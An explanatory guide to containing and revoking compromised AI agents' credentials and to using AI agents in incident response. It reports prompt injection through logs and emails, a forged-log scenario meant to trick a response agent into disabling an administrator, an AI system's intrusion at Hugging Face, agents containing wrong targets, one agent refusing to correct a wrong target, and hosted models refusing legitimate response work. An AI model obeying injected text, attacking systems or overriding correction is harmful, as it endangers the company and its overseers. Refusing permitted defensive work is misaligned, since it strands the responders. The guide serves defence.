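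Microsoft's "Confirm compromise" command sets an agent's risk level to high, but it blocks the agent only if the company already has a policy that blocks high-risk agents. "Disable" prevents all sign-ins even without such a policy. An agent's owner or sponsor, the person accountable for it, can also disable it from their own account page, which helps when no administrator is available.

### Log fields that connect a user to a result

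Investigators need to trace a request from the person who made it to the change it caused. Microsoft recommends recording most of the fields in this table, and ASD's ACSC adds the results of tool calls. Adding the credential ID is useful because it can show which key or token to revoke.

| Field | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 03:07:12 UTC | The order of events |
| Correlation ID | c-7f31 | Which entries in different systems belong together |
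| User | manager@example.com | Who the agent was acting for, if anyone |
| Agent identity | support-agent | Which agent acted |
| Role | ticket-writer | Which permissions it was using |
| Effective scope | tickets.create | The limit in force at that moment |
| Credential ID | key-12 | Which credential to disable |
| Tool and action | create_ticket | What the agent asked for |
| Resource | ticket 4821 | What it affected |
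| Result | created | Whether the action succeeded |

The agent's software, the tool and the ticketing system should all record the same correlation ID, so that investigators don't have to match entries by time. Logs should identify the credential by a label or fingerprint, since logging the key itself creates another copy to steal.

Entra marks agents in its sign-in and audit logs. In an audit entry, any "agentType" value other than "notAgentic" means an agent was involved. Google Cloud records delegation in a separate field. Investigators can search that field to find actions that a compromised identity took through a service account.

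### Cutting off each form of identity

| Form | First action | What the team still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | Disable the account or deny its permissions | Tokens that some services may still accept |
| Delegated OAuth grant | Withdraw the grant, or block the application if its vendor lost many tokens | Sessions and accounts the attacker reached through it |
| Impersonation | Remove the agent's ability to act as users, then end the affected sessions | Saved logins on the agent's computer |
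| Shared token | Revoke the token | Legitimate work that has stopped |

On Google Cloud, an administrator can't revoke a service account's access tokens, and deleting the key that produced them doesn't invalidate them. To stop the tokens from working, the administrator has to disable the account, delete it or deny its permissions. If the attacker may be able to generate tokens through the account, the administrator also has to remove the role that allows this.

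A coding agent that borrowed a developer's login needs different treatment. Google Cloud lets an administrator withdraw its command-line tool's access to that user's account. An investigator who has found the refresh token or the access token can also revoke it directly, which invalidates the other. The team has to clean or isolate the computer before the developer signs in again, because an attacker who still controls it may copy the new tokens.

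For a routine key change, Google Cloud recommends creating a new key, deploying it everywhere and then removing the old one. This avoids an outage, but a stolen copy of the old key keeps working until every program has switched. During an active theft, the team should usually accept the outage and disable the old key immediately.

#### Agents that share a blueprint

Microsoft's agent identities rely on a shared blueprint for their tokens. Disabling one agent is therefore enough if only that agent is misbehaving, but not if someone has stolen the blueprint's credential. Disabling the blueprint blocks all its existing agents and prevents it from creating new ones.

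Some blueprints belong to an outside vendor. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a guide from a monitoring company's research team, explains that the customer can't see or replace such a blueprint's credentials. The customer can disable the agents in its own tenant, but the vendor has to replace the credential. The guide also warns that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can use its agents in every customer's tenant.

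If the team can't tell which agents are affected, it can temporarily block all agents using three Microsoft policies. One blocks agents acting under their own identities, another blocks agents with user accounts, and the third stops people from signing in to agents. The block is reversible, but other agents may fail, and some Microsoft products may fall back to ordinary application identities that lack agent-specific tracking. Microsoft cautions that a general ban can also push teams towards such identities, which would make the next incident harder to investigate.

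### The residual window

The length of the residual window, the delay before a cut-off takes effect everywhere, depends on how each system checks tokens.

A self-contained token includes the user's or agent's name, its permissions and its expiry time, all covered by the issuer's signature. The ticketing system can check the signature with the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the system may still accept the token after someone disables the agent. With a reference token, the ticketing system has to query the issuer to find out what the token allows, so the issuer can reject the token as soon as the team revokes it. A service can also accept a self-contained token but look up the account's current permissions on every request.

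After responders decide to revoke an agent's access, the window at each service stays open until the agent's token expires or the service learns of the decision, whichever comes first. If the mail service learns of it in five minutes, but the ticketing system checks tokens locally and the agent's token has 40 minutes left, the window for the whole incident is 40 minutes. The window doesn't close while the attacker has a working refresh token or client secret.

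| Platform | Lifetime of the credential | Documented delay after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra | 1 hour by default, or up to 28 hours with continuous access evaluation | Up to 15 minutes where continuous access evaluation works; otherwise until the token expires |
| Google Cloud service accounts | Up to 60 minutes by default, or 12 hours if the company allows it | Typically 2 minutes for a policy change, but possibly 7 minutes or longer |
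| AWS roles | 1 hour by default, or up to 12 hours | Possibly a few minutes for a policy change |

At the mail example's rate of 50 messages a second, an attacker could read 6,000 messages in two minutes and 45,000 in 15 minutes.

The Google figures for policy changes come from Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*. Removing an agent from a group is a slower way to cut off its access, typically taking several minutes and possibly hours. Removing a member also tends to take effect more slowly than adding one. In an emergency, a responder should therefore deny the agent's permissions directly.

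Temporary AWS credentials other than role sessions can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. That guide says administrators can revoke the credentials, while AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says they can't, but both advise removing all of the credentials' permissions. This works even while the credentials remain valid, because AWS checks permissions on each request.

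A policy that denies older sessions might look like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateLessThan": { "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-05T03:20:00Z" }
  }
}
```

This blocks a thief who copied a session credential before 03:20, along with everyone else who was using the role at the time. AWS notes that it has no effect on requests signed with a long-term key, because those requests contain no issue time. It also doesn't stop the agent from starting a new session at 03:21, so it works much better against a stolen credential than against an agent that has been deceived.

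### Continuous access evaluation

Microsoft tried to shrink the residual window by shortening token lifetimes, but found that this made applications less reliable without removing the risk. It now uses continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies a service of important events and the service can reject a token before it expires. Microsoft describes the process for a user:

1. An application gets an access token from Entra.
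2. An administrator revokes the user's refresh tokens, and Entra notifies the service.
3. The application presents its access token, which hasn't expired.
4. The service finds the revocation event and refuses the request.
5. The application returns to Entra, which makes the user sign in again.

Disabling the user, changing the password or assigning a high risk rating can also trigger a refusal. A service can enforce some network location rules immediately because it receives the source address directly with each request.

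Few Microsoft services support continuous access evaluation. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on the security company ERNW's blog, reports that only 33 of the 740 services tested supported it, counting only services whose tokens the researchers could inspect. Azure Key Vault and Azure Storage showed no sign of it, although attackers have used stolen application secrets to copy data from both.

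Where it did work, SharePoint Online and Teams mostly cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange Online often took up to five minutes. All of these times were within Microsoft's stated limit of 15 minutes, but they are rough guides because the researchers took only three measurements for each combination of service and event.

The application also has to request the protection. A thief with an ordinary refresh token can ask for a plain access token, which these events don't revoke, so the responder also has to revoke the refresh token.

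Microsoft lets protected tokens last up to 28 hours because it no longer relies on expiry to end access. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If a relevant event never reaches the service, a thief could use a stolen token for more than a day instead of an hour. In Insinuator's sample, only seven of the 33 services issued the longer tokens. Administrators can restore the usual lifetime by setting how often users must sign in.

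#### Applications and agents

An agent under a service account gets less protection than a user. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits support to requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's main programming interface. It excludes managed identities, accounts whose credentials Azure handles automatically. Access ends when the account is disabled, deleted, or rated high risk. Microsoft's page doesn't mention agent identities, so a company should test whether this protection works for them before counting on it.

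*Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes how an administrator can mark an application as compromised. Entra then revokes the application's access if its token supports continuous access evaluation. A separate policy must block the application from signing in again, or a deceived agent might get a new token and continue.

### Stolen signing keys

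An attacker who steals the private key that an authorization server uses to sign tokens can forge a token naming the support manager, then another naming the chief executive, each with a new expiry time. A service that checks tokens locally will accept both because their signatures are correct.

Revoking individual tokens can't contain this, since the attacker can always create another and the server has no record of the forged ones. Changing the manager's password doesn't help either. The company has to replace the signing key:

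1. Create a new key pair somewhere the attacker can't reach.
2. Publish the new public key and sign all new tokens with the new private key.
3. Make every service stop trusting the old public key, including any stored copy.
4. Send a test token signed with the old key to each service and confirm that it fails.

When a company routinely replaces a signing key, services accept both the old and new keys until the old tokens have expired. After a theft, that overlap would let the attacker keep using forged tokens, so the company has to remove the old key at once. All legitimate tokens signed with that key then fail too, and users and agents need new ones. Investigators can look for forged tokens by comparing the tokens that services accepted with the server's record of those it issued.

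Most companies don't hold the keys that Microsoft or Google uses to sign tokens. A company may hold its own token-signing key if it runs an authorization server, a SPIRE server or a credential broker that issues tokens. An agent's private key is less powerful than a signing key, because someone who steals it can usually get tokens only for that agent, and only until an administrator removes the key.

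### Sub-agents and new credentials

ASD's ACSC notes that agents may start sub-agents or secondary tasks that operators can't always see. A sub-agent may have its own token, and an attacker may have used the agent's permissions to create a way back in. The team should search for anything created between the first suspicious action and the moment access ended.

On Google Cloud, an attacker's backup access can include new service account keys, user accounts and SSH keys. Entra's audit log records a new agent identity as "add service principal" and a new blueprint as "add application", so a search for "agent" could miss both. Datadog Security Labs recommends looking for changes to a blueprint's certificates and secrets. Sign-in logs can't replace these checks because they don't show backup keys the attacker hasn't used.

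The response team has to search more widely if an agent had certain permissions. In July 2026, Datadog Security Labs found that a company could still give an agent permission to change any user's login methods. If a compromised agent had that permission, the team would have to check whether it had added a phone or security key to anyone's account.

### Revocation across chains of agents

When agents pass work to each other, the team also has to decide which of the others should lose their permissions. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for this. They represent each delegation as an arrow in a graph:

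```
company -> support agent -> translator -> archive agent
company -> sales agent   -> translator
```

If the team withdraws the support agent's delegation to the translator, the translator still has permission from the sales agent, so it and the archive agent should keep working for sales. A system that revokes everything downstream of the withdrawn delegation would stop both agents. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation.

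The opposite error is under-revocation. Suppose the sales agent had never used the translator, and the archive agent belonged to another company. Both the translator and the archive agent should then lose their permissions, but a system that can revoke permissions only within its own company would leave the archive agent's in place.

Under VERA's rule, an agent loses authority if every chain that authorized it used the withdrawn delegation:

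```
T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})
```

When a delegation is withdrawn, the computer finds the agents that were connected to a trusted starting point by an unbroken chain before the withdrawal but no longer are. Those agents lose their authority.

During an incident, a team may withdraw many delegations at once, and the system has to calculate their effects together. If the team withdraws both the support agent's and the sales agent's delegations, the translator should lose its authority. A system that considers each withdrawal separately will find that the other delegation still supports the translator, and it will revoke nothing. In tests on random graphs, combining separate answers missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority in about 21% of cases.

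Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. Across 1,960 simulated withdrawals of authority, revoking the whole branch gave the correct result in 35.7% of cases, and revoking within one organization in 49.0%. The workflows were controlled examples, so these rates don't show how often the errors occur in companies.

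Each organization signs the delegations it gives and a list of those its agents have accepted. Another organization can then check the result without a central server, and it can detect a missing delegation because the signed list won't match. The check took less than half a second for 2,000 agents.

VERA doesn't deliver the decision to the systems that must act on it. It suggests budgeting for the delay by multiplying an agent's request rate by the sum of the cache lifetime and the delivery time. An agent that makes five requests a second could make 900 more if services cache permissions for 60 seconds and the decision takes 120 seconds to reach them.

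The rule also treats one valid chain as enough to authorize an agent, so it doesn't suit a task that needs two approvals. And it determines only whether an agent is authorized, which isn't always enough to decide what to do in an incident. If an attacker has hijacked the translator, the team must stop it even though the sales agent still authorizes it. The team may also need to check agents that received the translator's output, because they could have followed malicious instructions in it while keeping all their permissions.

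### Replacing secrets and undoing changes

Once the team has removed the hidden ways back in, it should replace every secret the agent could read, including keys in its files, passwords in the mail it opened and credentials in its memory. Logs may show that the agent read only some of them, but a missing entry doesn't prove that a secret is safe. The team should replace the most powerful secrets first, particularly any that can create other credentials.

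The team then uses a different identity to reverse the agent's changes. It can delete false tickets and restore genuine ones from a backup, but it should keep a copy of the false tickets as evidence. Restoring the whole ticketing system to the previous day would also erase legitimate work done since then, so a list of the agent's changes is valuable.

Some actions cannot be reliably undone. Zhou and Zhang note that a refund may compensate for an unwanted purchase, but nothing can reverse an unauthorized disclosure. If the support agent sent customers' messages to a stranger, deleting the ticket prevents further viewing, but the company still has to treat the messages as exposed.

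If a purchase request timed out, the agent may have bought something without receiving confirmation, and repeating the request could lead to a second purchase. The team should ask the supplier for the order's status before retrying the purchase or releasing the money set aside for it.

### Bringing the agent back

An agent's memory can contain the cause of an incident. Suppose a malicious email led the support agent to save a note that all refund requests should also go to an outside address. Replacing the agent's key would not remove the note. The team should clear the agent's memory or restore a copy from before it read the email. The team also has to remove the email from the mailbox and check any instructions, scripts or tool settings the agent could have edited.

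Narrower permissions should block the action that caused the harm. If the agent leaked mail through public tickets, it might be limited to creating internal ones. After an error like PocketOS's, the agent might lose the ability to delete anything in production. The phased access that ASD's ACSC recommends for new agents also suits restored ones.

Re-enabling a compromised account too early can let the attacker back in. Google Cloud tells administrators to wait at least 60 minutes before re-enabling a disabled service account, or longer if the company allows longer-lived tokens, so that the stolen token can expire. Microsoft tells them to replace a compromised agent's credentials before re-enabling it, or to retire the agent.

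If the agent had impersonated a user and the team disabled that user's account, the user may also face a delay after the team re-enables it. SharePoint Online and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognize a re-enabled account, and Exchange Online typically takes 35 to 40 minutes.

### Immediate shutdown or read-only access

Shutting down an agent also stops its useful work, so a team may prefer to remove only its ability to make changes. ASD's ACSC recommends automatic rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and designs that keep some functions working after a failure. With read-only access, the support agent could still summarize mail while people open the tickets.

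Restricting an agent to read-only access is reasonable if the agent made an error, the harm came from its changes, and the information it reads isn't sensitive. It is a poor response to a stolen credential, because the thief can keep copying data. It is also risky for a deceived agent, which can still leak what it reads, so the team must also block that agent's outgoing messages and connections.

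Restricting an agent may also take longer than disabling it. A self-contained token lists the permissions the agent had when it got the token, so removing the agent's write role may have no effect until the token expires. Insinuator points out that the events Microsoft documents for continuous access evaluation include disabling an account but not removing a role.

Shutdown is therefore the safer default when the cause is unknown. A company that can't tolerate a shutdown should prepare a manual substitute and test the restricted mode, including how long it takes to apply.

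### A rehearsal with measurable targets

Microsoft's advice to rehearse shutdown and recovery doesn't include numerical targets. A company can set its own using a copy of the support agent, a test mailbox and invented customer data.

The organizers email the copy an instruction to create 50 tickets. They also start a sub-agent, add a spare key and put a duplicate of the agent's access token on another computer. That computer sends each service a harmless read request every 10 seconds, as Insinuator's researchers did, until the service refuses it. The response team knows only that someone has reported strange tickets.

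| Measure | Example target |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent and its triggers | 5 minutes after the alert, with no new run when another email arrives |
| List every identity the agent used | 10 minutes, with none missing |
| Make every service refuse the copied token | 15 minutes after the decision |
| Find the sub-agent and the spare key | 1 hour, with both found |
| Trace a ticket to the user, agent, role and tool call | 15 minutes, using only the logs |
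| Remove the 50 false tickets | 2 hours, with no genuine ticket lost |
| Restore the agent | 4 hours, with the harmful action blocked |

These targets are starting points that a company should adjust to the harm its agent could cause. The 15-minute target for the copied token matches Microsoft's stated limit for continuous access evaluation. If a service that checks tokens locally takes an hour to reject the copied token, practice won't make it faster. The company would have to shorten token lifetimes, change how the service checks tokens, or accept the harm that could happen in that hour.

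The team should repeat the exercise for each cause, because a team that has practiced only one may mistake its usual first action for containment. When the cause is theft, the agent is already off but the copied token still works. When the agent has been deceived, the platform issues it a new credential as soon as the team replaces the old one. When the cause is an error, there is no malicious email, and the team has to find the faulty instruction or permission.

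In the final test, the organizers should give the restored agent the same malicious email again. Even if the agent ignores it 20 times in a row, its true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The organizers should therefore also make the harmful request directly with the agent's credential and confirm that the ticketing system rejects it.

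## AI agents that carry out the response

A security team can give much of the containment work to its own AI agent. Such an agent reads logs and alerts, and may also be able to disable accounts, isolate machines or replace credentials. Such products are already on sale. In July, SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) described one that automatically contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts.

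A response agent is among the most privileged identities in a company. An incident can start anywhere, so the agent needs to read almost everything. It can lock people out, including the administrators who would otherwise stop it. If it replaces credentials, it may also see the new ones. An attacker who gained control of the agent could follow the investigation and lock out the people running it.

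The agent can also do serious damage when no attacker controls it. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) describes companies that improvise containment and cause more harm than the attacker because nobody had worked out which parts of the business depended on the system they shut down. Saul runs the AWS team that helps customers respond to incidents.

### Evidence that attackers write

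A response agent has to read logs that can contain text written by attackers. Failed sign-in records include the username somebody typed, and web server logs include the addresses visitors request. An attacker can put instructions in either without access to the company's systems. David C's suggestion to reduce an agent's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text would prevent a response agent from acting on an incident.

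In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested such attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Their most effective technique corrupted 96% of the incident summaries when the model had no defenses, usually by making it omit the attack or play it down. When they restricted the summaries to fixed templates, the technique still worked 38% of the time. A person who approves a response may read only the summary, so the approval screen should also show the original log entries and who could have written them.

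*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that debug cloud systems. When the agents were free to fix what they found, they issued the exact command planted in a log in 0% to 86% of trials, depending on the model. When they were told only to investigate and report, seven of the eight issued the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials, but Meta's Llama 3.3 70B still issued it in 30%. The instruction helps, but giving an investigating agent only read-only tools is safer.

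### Hugging Face's response in July 2026

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the AI platform used agents during a real intrusion by an autonomous AI system. The company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and the combination of several signals revealed the compromise. Analysis agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI (2026) later identified its own models as the source of the attack.

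Hugging Face first tried commercially hosted models for the analysis, which required sending them large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and used it on the company's own systems.

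This also kept the credentials in the attack data inside the company. Investigation logs often contain working keys, so sending the logs to a hosted model gives another organization a copy of those keys.

A model that refuses a task can stop a response agent as effectively as an outage. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends testing response tools on real malicious material before an incident and keeping a local model available. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) compares a tested fallback model to a retainer with an incident response firm, which a company arranges before it needs help.

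Hugging Face's account is good evidence that agents can help investigate a real intrusion. It is weaker evidence of their speed and accuracy, because the company compared the hours the work took with its own expectation and didn't report how many mistakes the agents made. The company also didn't say that agents disabled accounts or replaced credentials on their own, so the case doesn't show whether automatic containment is safe.

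The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions the company could recover, so it omits any that left no trace. Fortune (2026) reports that the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an outside analysis in August, but it focused on the attacking agents, so it probably reveals little about how well the defending agents performed.

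Fast analysis also didn't show which machines were clean. According to SANS, a security training organization, the Hugging Face team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell the attacking agents' leftover code from real malware. Rob T. Lee wrote the SANS piece and helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's review of the incident, which drew on the team's own account, so the piece and the review don't independently confirm each other.

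### How often response agents act wrongly

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured what agents do when they can contain an attack. In each simulated incident, an attacker stole a password through a phishing email and then moved towards the company's data. The agent had 15 steps to search logs, read emails, isolate machines, block domains or reset users. Some of the evidence contained instructions from the attacker. Four models each handled 40 incidents.

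| Model | Incidents in which it took any containment action | Incidents with at least one wrong containment action | Average step of the first action | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against innocent targets, taking a little over four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. These rates don't describe current agents, because developers have since released stronger models, and Barnes tested only one kind of attack and had no human comparison. Still, the results show that an agent can find the attacker and be unsafe to trust with containment.

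*SIR-Bench* (2026) measured the earlier step of deciding whether an alert is real. Its agent detected 461 of 475 attacks (97%), compared with the 85% to 90% that the paper gives as typical for experienced analysts. The agent also raised false alarms in 85 of 319 harmless cases.

Harmless alerts are usually far more common than that. Suppose a company has 1,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks. At the same error rates, the agent would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 264 harmless alerts. If it disabled an account for each alert it flagged, about 96% of the disabled accounts would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

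An agent that only sorts alerts can cause harm by closing an alert about a real attack, so its permission to close alerts needs its own limit. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports a simulation in which a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also discarded 31% to 44% of the attacks. Canale then added fixed rules that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and limited which others the model could close. With these rules, the model discarded none of the 25 attacks left for it to decide in three simulated companies, but it discarded four attacks in three new simulated companies.

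Agents may also stop too early. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on compromised cloud machines. They reliably found the problems an alert had pointed to, but struggled to look for others and to finish the repair. A team that relied on such an agent could restore a system while the attacker's spare key still worked.

### Australia's guidance on agents in cyber defense

On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published guidance in response to the Hugging Face incident. It describes agents as a potential "force multiplier for cyber defenders" but, like the Five Eyes guidance, recommends starting with low-risk tasks and extending access in phases. It also calls for human approval of high-impact actions and for ways to halt the agent and reverse its actions.

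Under this approach, a company would let an agent sort alerts and gather evidence before letting it disable anyone's account. The guidance doesn't specify which response actions count as high-impact, so each company has to decide that before an incident.

### Separate identities for investigation and action

The safest design gives investigation and containment to separate agents with separate credentials. The investigating agent reads the hostile material, including the raw logs, but can't change anything. The containment agent never sees the logs. It receives a short structured request that names the case, the target and the proposed action, and it can choose only from a fixed list of actions.

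*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) proposes enforcing a list of permitted actions from outside the model, so that a successful prompt injection can trigger only those actions. However, the list can't ensure that the agent picks the right target.

Separating the agents can't ensure that either. In a simulated incident in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), an analyst agent correctly identified the compromised machine, but the lead agent had contained a different one. The analyst objected and cited its evidence, but the lead refused to change the target. A disagreement between agents should therefore pause the action and alert a person.

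#### Access tied to one case

The action agent should have only just-in-time access. The person in charge of an incident grants the agent permissions for that case, and they expire when the case closes or after a few hours. NHI Mgmt Group, drawing on a blog post by the identity vendor Strata Identity, recommends recording the agent, the person responsible, the tool and the scope when permission is granted. An investigator can then see who authorized an action without piecing it together from several logs.

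#### Which actions need a person

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important test of whether to automate an action, because a reversible mistake harms the company only temporarily. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a person's approval doesn't make an action any easier to undo. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a three-tier system in which an agent gathers information automatically, takes reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, after a second agent has checked the reasoning, and needs an analyst's approval for any other action.

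A company might divide the actions like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Nothing to undo, though the agent could leak what it reads | Automatic within an open case |
| End an employee's sessions | Yes, the employee signs in again | Approved in advance |
| Isolate one laptop for an hour | Yes, after some lost work | Approved in advance, with an hourly limit |
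| Isolate a production server | Only partly, because customers may have left | Human approval |
| Disable an administrator's account | Yes, but the team loses that administrator in the meantime | Approval by a second administrator |
| Replace a shared credential | No, every program that used it needs the new one | Human approval |
| Erase and rebuild a machine | No | Human approval, after someone copies the evidence |
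| Delete logs or disable emergency accounts | No | Never available to the agent |

Software outside the model has to enforce these rules. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) had two models draft response plans for 200 real incidents at a financial company. Putting the company's policy in the prompt made one model break the rules much more often and changed the other's behavior only slightly. A fixed check then removed 466 containment and recovery steps that required an approval nobody had given. Even without those steps, the plans covered just as many of the tasks that human analysts had carried out.

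#### Approvals that mean something

An approver needs to know exactly what will happen. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design in which the approver sees who made the request, the reason, the exact command and a preview of its effects. The approval expires and covers only that command, so an agent can't reuse it against another account.

People who supervise a competent system tend to stop checking its work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) would therefore give a company credit for human approval only if its log shows that people actually review the requests. A company could check how long approvers take, how often they refuse, and whether they open the evidence. Canale's simulated attacks include a privileged insider who obtains a multi-person approval within seconds, so a company may want a separate alert for very fast approvals.

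#### Protected logs and emergency access

Both agents should send their logs to a system where they can add entries but not edit or delete them, because the team needs these records most when it suspects its own response agent. SENTINEL-RL's tamper-evident log records the evidence and policy version behind each decision, along with the person's approval.

The team also needs a way in if the agent locks out every administrator or the identity provider fails. Companies often keep emergency accounts, known as break-glass accounts, for this purpose. Staff should be able to sign in to the most important systems with these accounts without the usual identity provider, using hardware keys that the company stores in a safe. The response agent must not have permission to change the accounts. Every use should alert several people, since an insider could misuse an account when there is no emergency.

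The Cloud Security Alliance recommends an emergency shutdown that works independently of the agent, and SANS recommends deciding in advance who may use it. To test both, the team can switch off the agent and the identity provider, then check whether someone can still disable one account and restore another.

### A forged case against an administrator

Suppose an attacker has stolen an ordinary employee's password and wants to lock out the administrator on duty that night. The attacker makes a series of failed sign-ins under the administrator's name and adds text to the username field written like a security analyst's note, saying the administrator's account is compromised and should be disabled. The attacker also emails the security team, posing as a manager with the same concern.

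A single agent with standing permissions might treat these as two independent reports and disable the account. The attacker would have removed a defender without stealing the agent's credential. With separate identities, the case would go differently:

1. The investigating agent is deceived and asks for the account to be disabled. It has to attach the original evidence.
2. A fixed rule checks where the evidence came from. Disabling an administrator requires at least one record that an outsider couldn't have written, such as a successful sign-in from an unknown device. The username field and the email don't qualify, so the rule blocks the request.
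3. The action agent takes a step that the company approved in advance and ends the administrator's sessions. The real administrator signs in again with a second factor a minute later.
4. The system alerts a second administrator, who reads the original entries and calls the first on a number from the staff directory.
5. The team investigates where the failed sign-ins and the email came from, which may lead it to the stolen password.

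The rule in the second step doesn't depend on either model detecting the deception. It can fail if the attacker really has signed in as the administrator, because the evidence would then be genuine. In that case, disabling the account may be right, and the second administrator can approve it after the phone call.

If the second administrator approves the request by mistake, someone can use an emergency account to reverse it. Recovery could still take a while, since some services are slow to recognize a re-enabled account.

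### Is human approval too slow?

In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) argues for letting AI detect and fix threats at machine speed. Some attacks move faster than an approver can. In the mail example, an attacker could read 30,000 messages during a ten-minute wait for approval. An agent that cut off access within 30 seconds would limit that to 1,500 messages, if the mail service enforced the decision immediately.

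Human reviewers can also reject the right action. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models two security teams, one that can review 12% of its alerts and one that reviews them all. Full review cuts the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection of real attacks falls from 97.1% to 88.5%. Detection falls because the paper assumes that analysts recognize 90% of attacks, so a company with better analysts would see a smaller drop.

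Approving reversible steps in advance answers much of this objection. The agent can end a session or isolate a laptop immediately, while a person decides whether to disable the account or rebuild the machine. The 264 false alarms in the earlier example would then mean 264 people signing in again, which is irritating but much less harmful than disabling their accounts.

However, attackers can exploit steps that need no approval. Someone who learns that the agent ends a user's sessions after ten failed sign-ins could repeatedly disconnect the whole security team. The company therefore needs a limit on how many people or machines the agent can affect in an hour. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes such limits and a rule that the agent must hand the incident to a person after repeated failed fixes.

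The Hugging Face case suggests that approval may not be the main delay. The recovered actions span more than four days, so a ten-minute wait for approval would have made little difference to the total. Among other improvements, the company later made serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. An approval process also needs someone awake to answer it.

A few urgent actions are also hard to reverse, such as shutting down a payment server while an attacker is copying card numbers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that if a decision can't wait for a competent person to review it, the company must either let the agent act without approval for each action or not automate the decision. The company can sometimes avoid this choice by taking a milder step first. Blocking the server's connections to unfamiliar addresses might stop the theft while customers keep paying,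 and a person could then decide whether to shut the server down.
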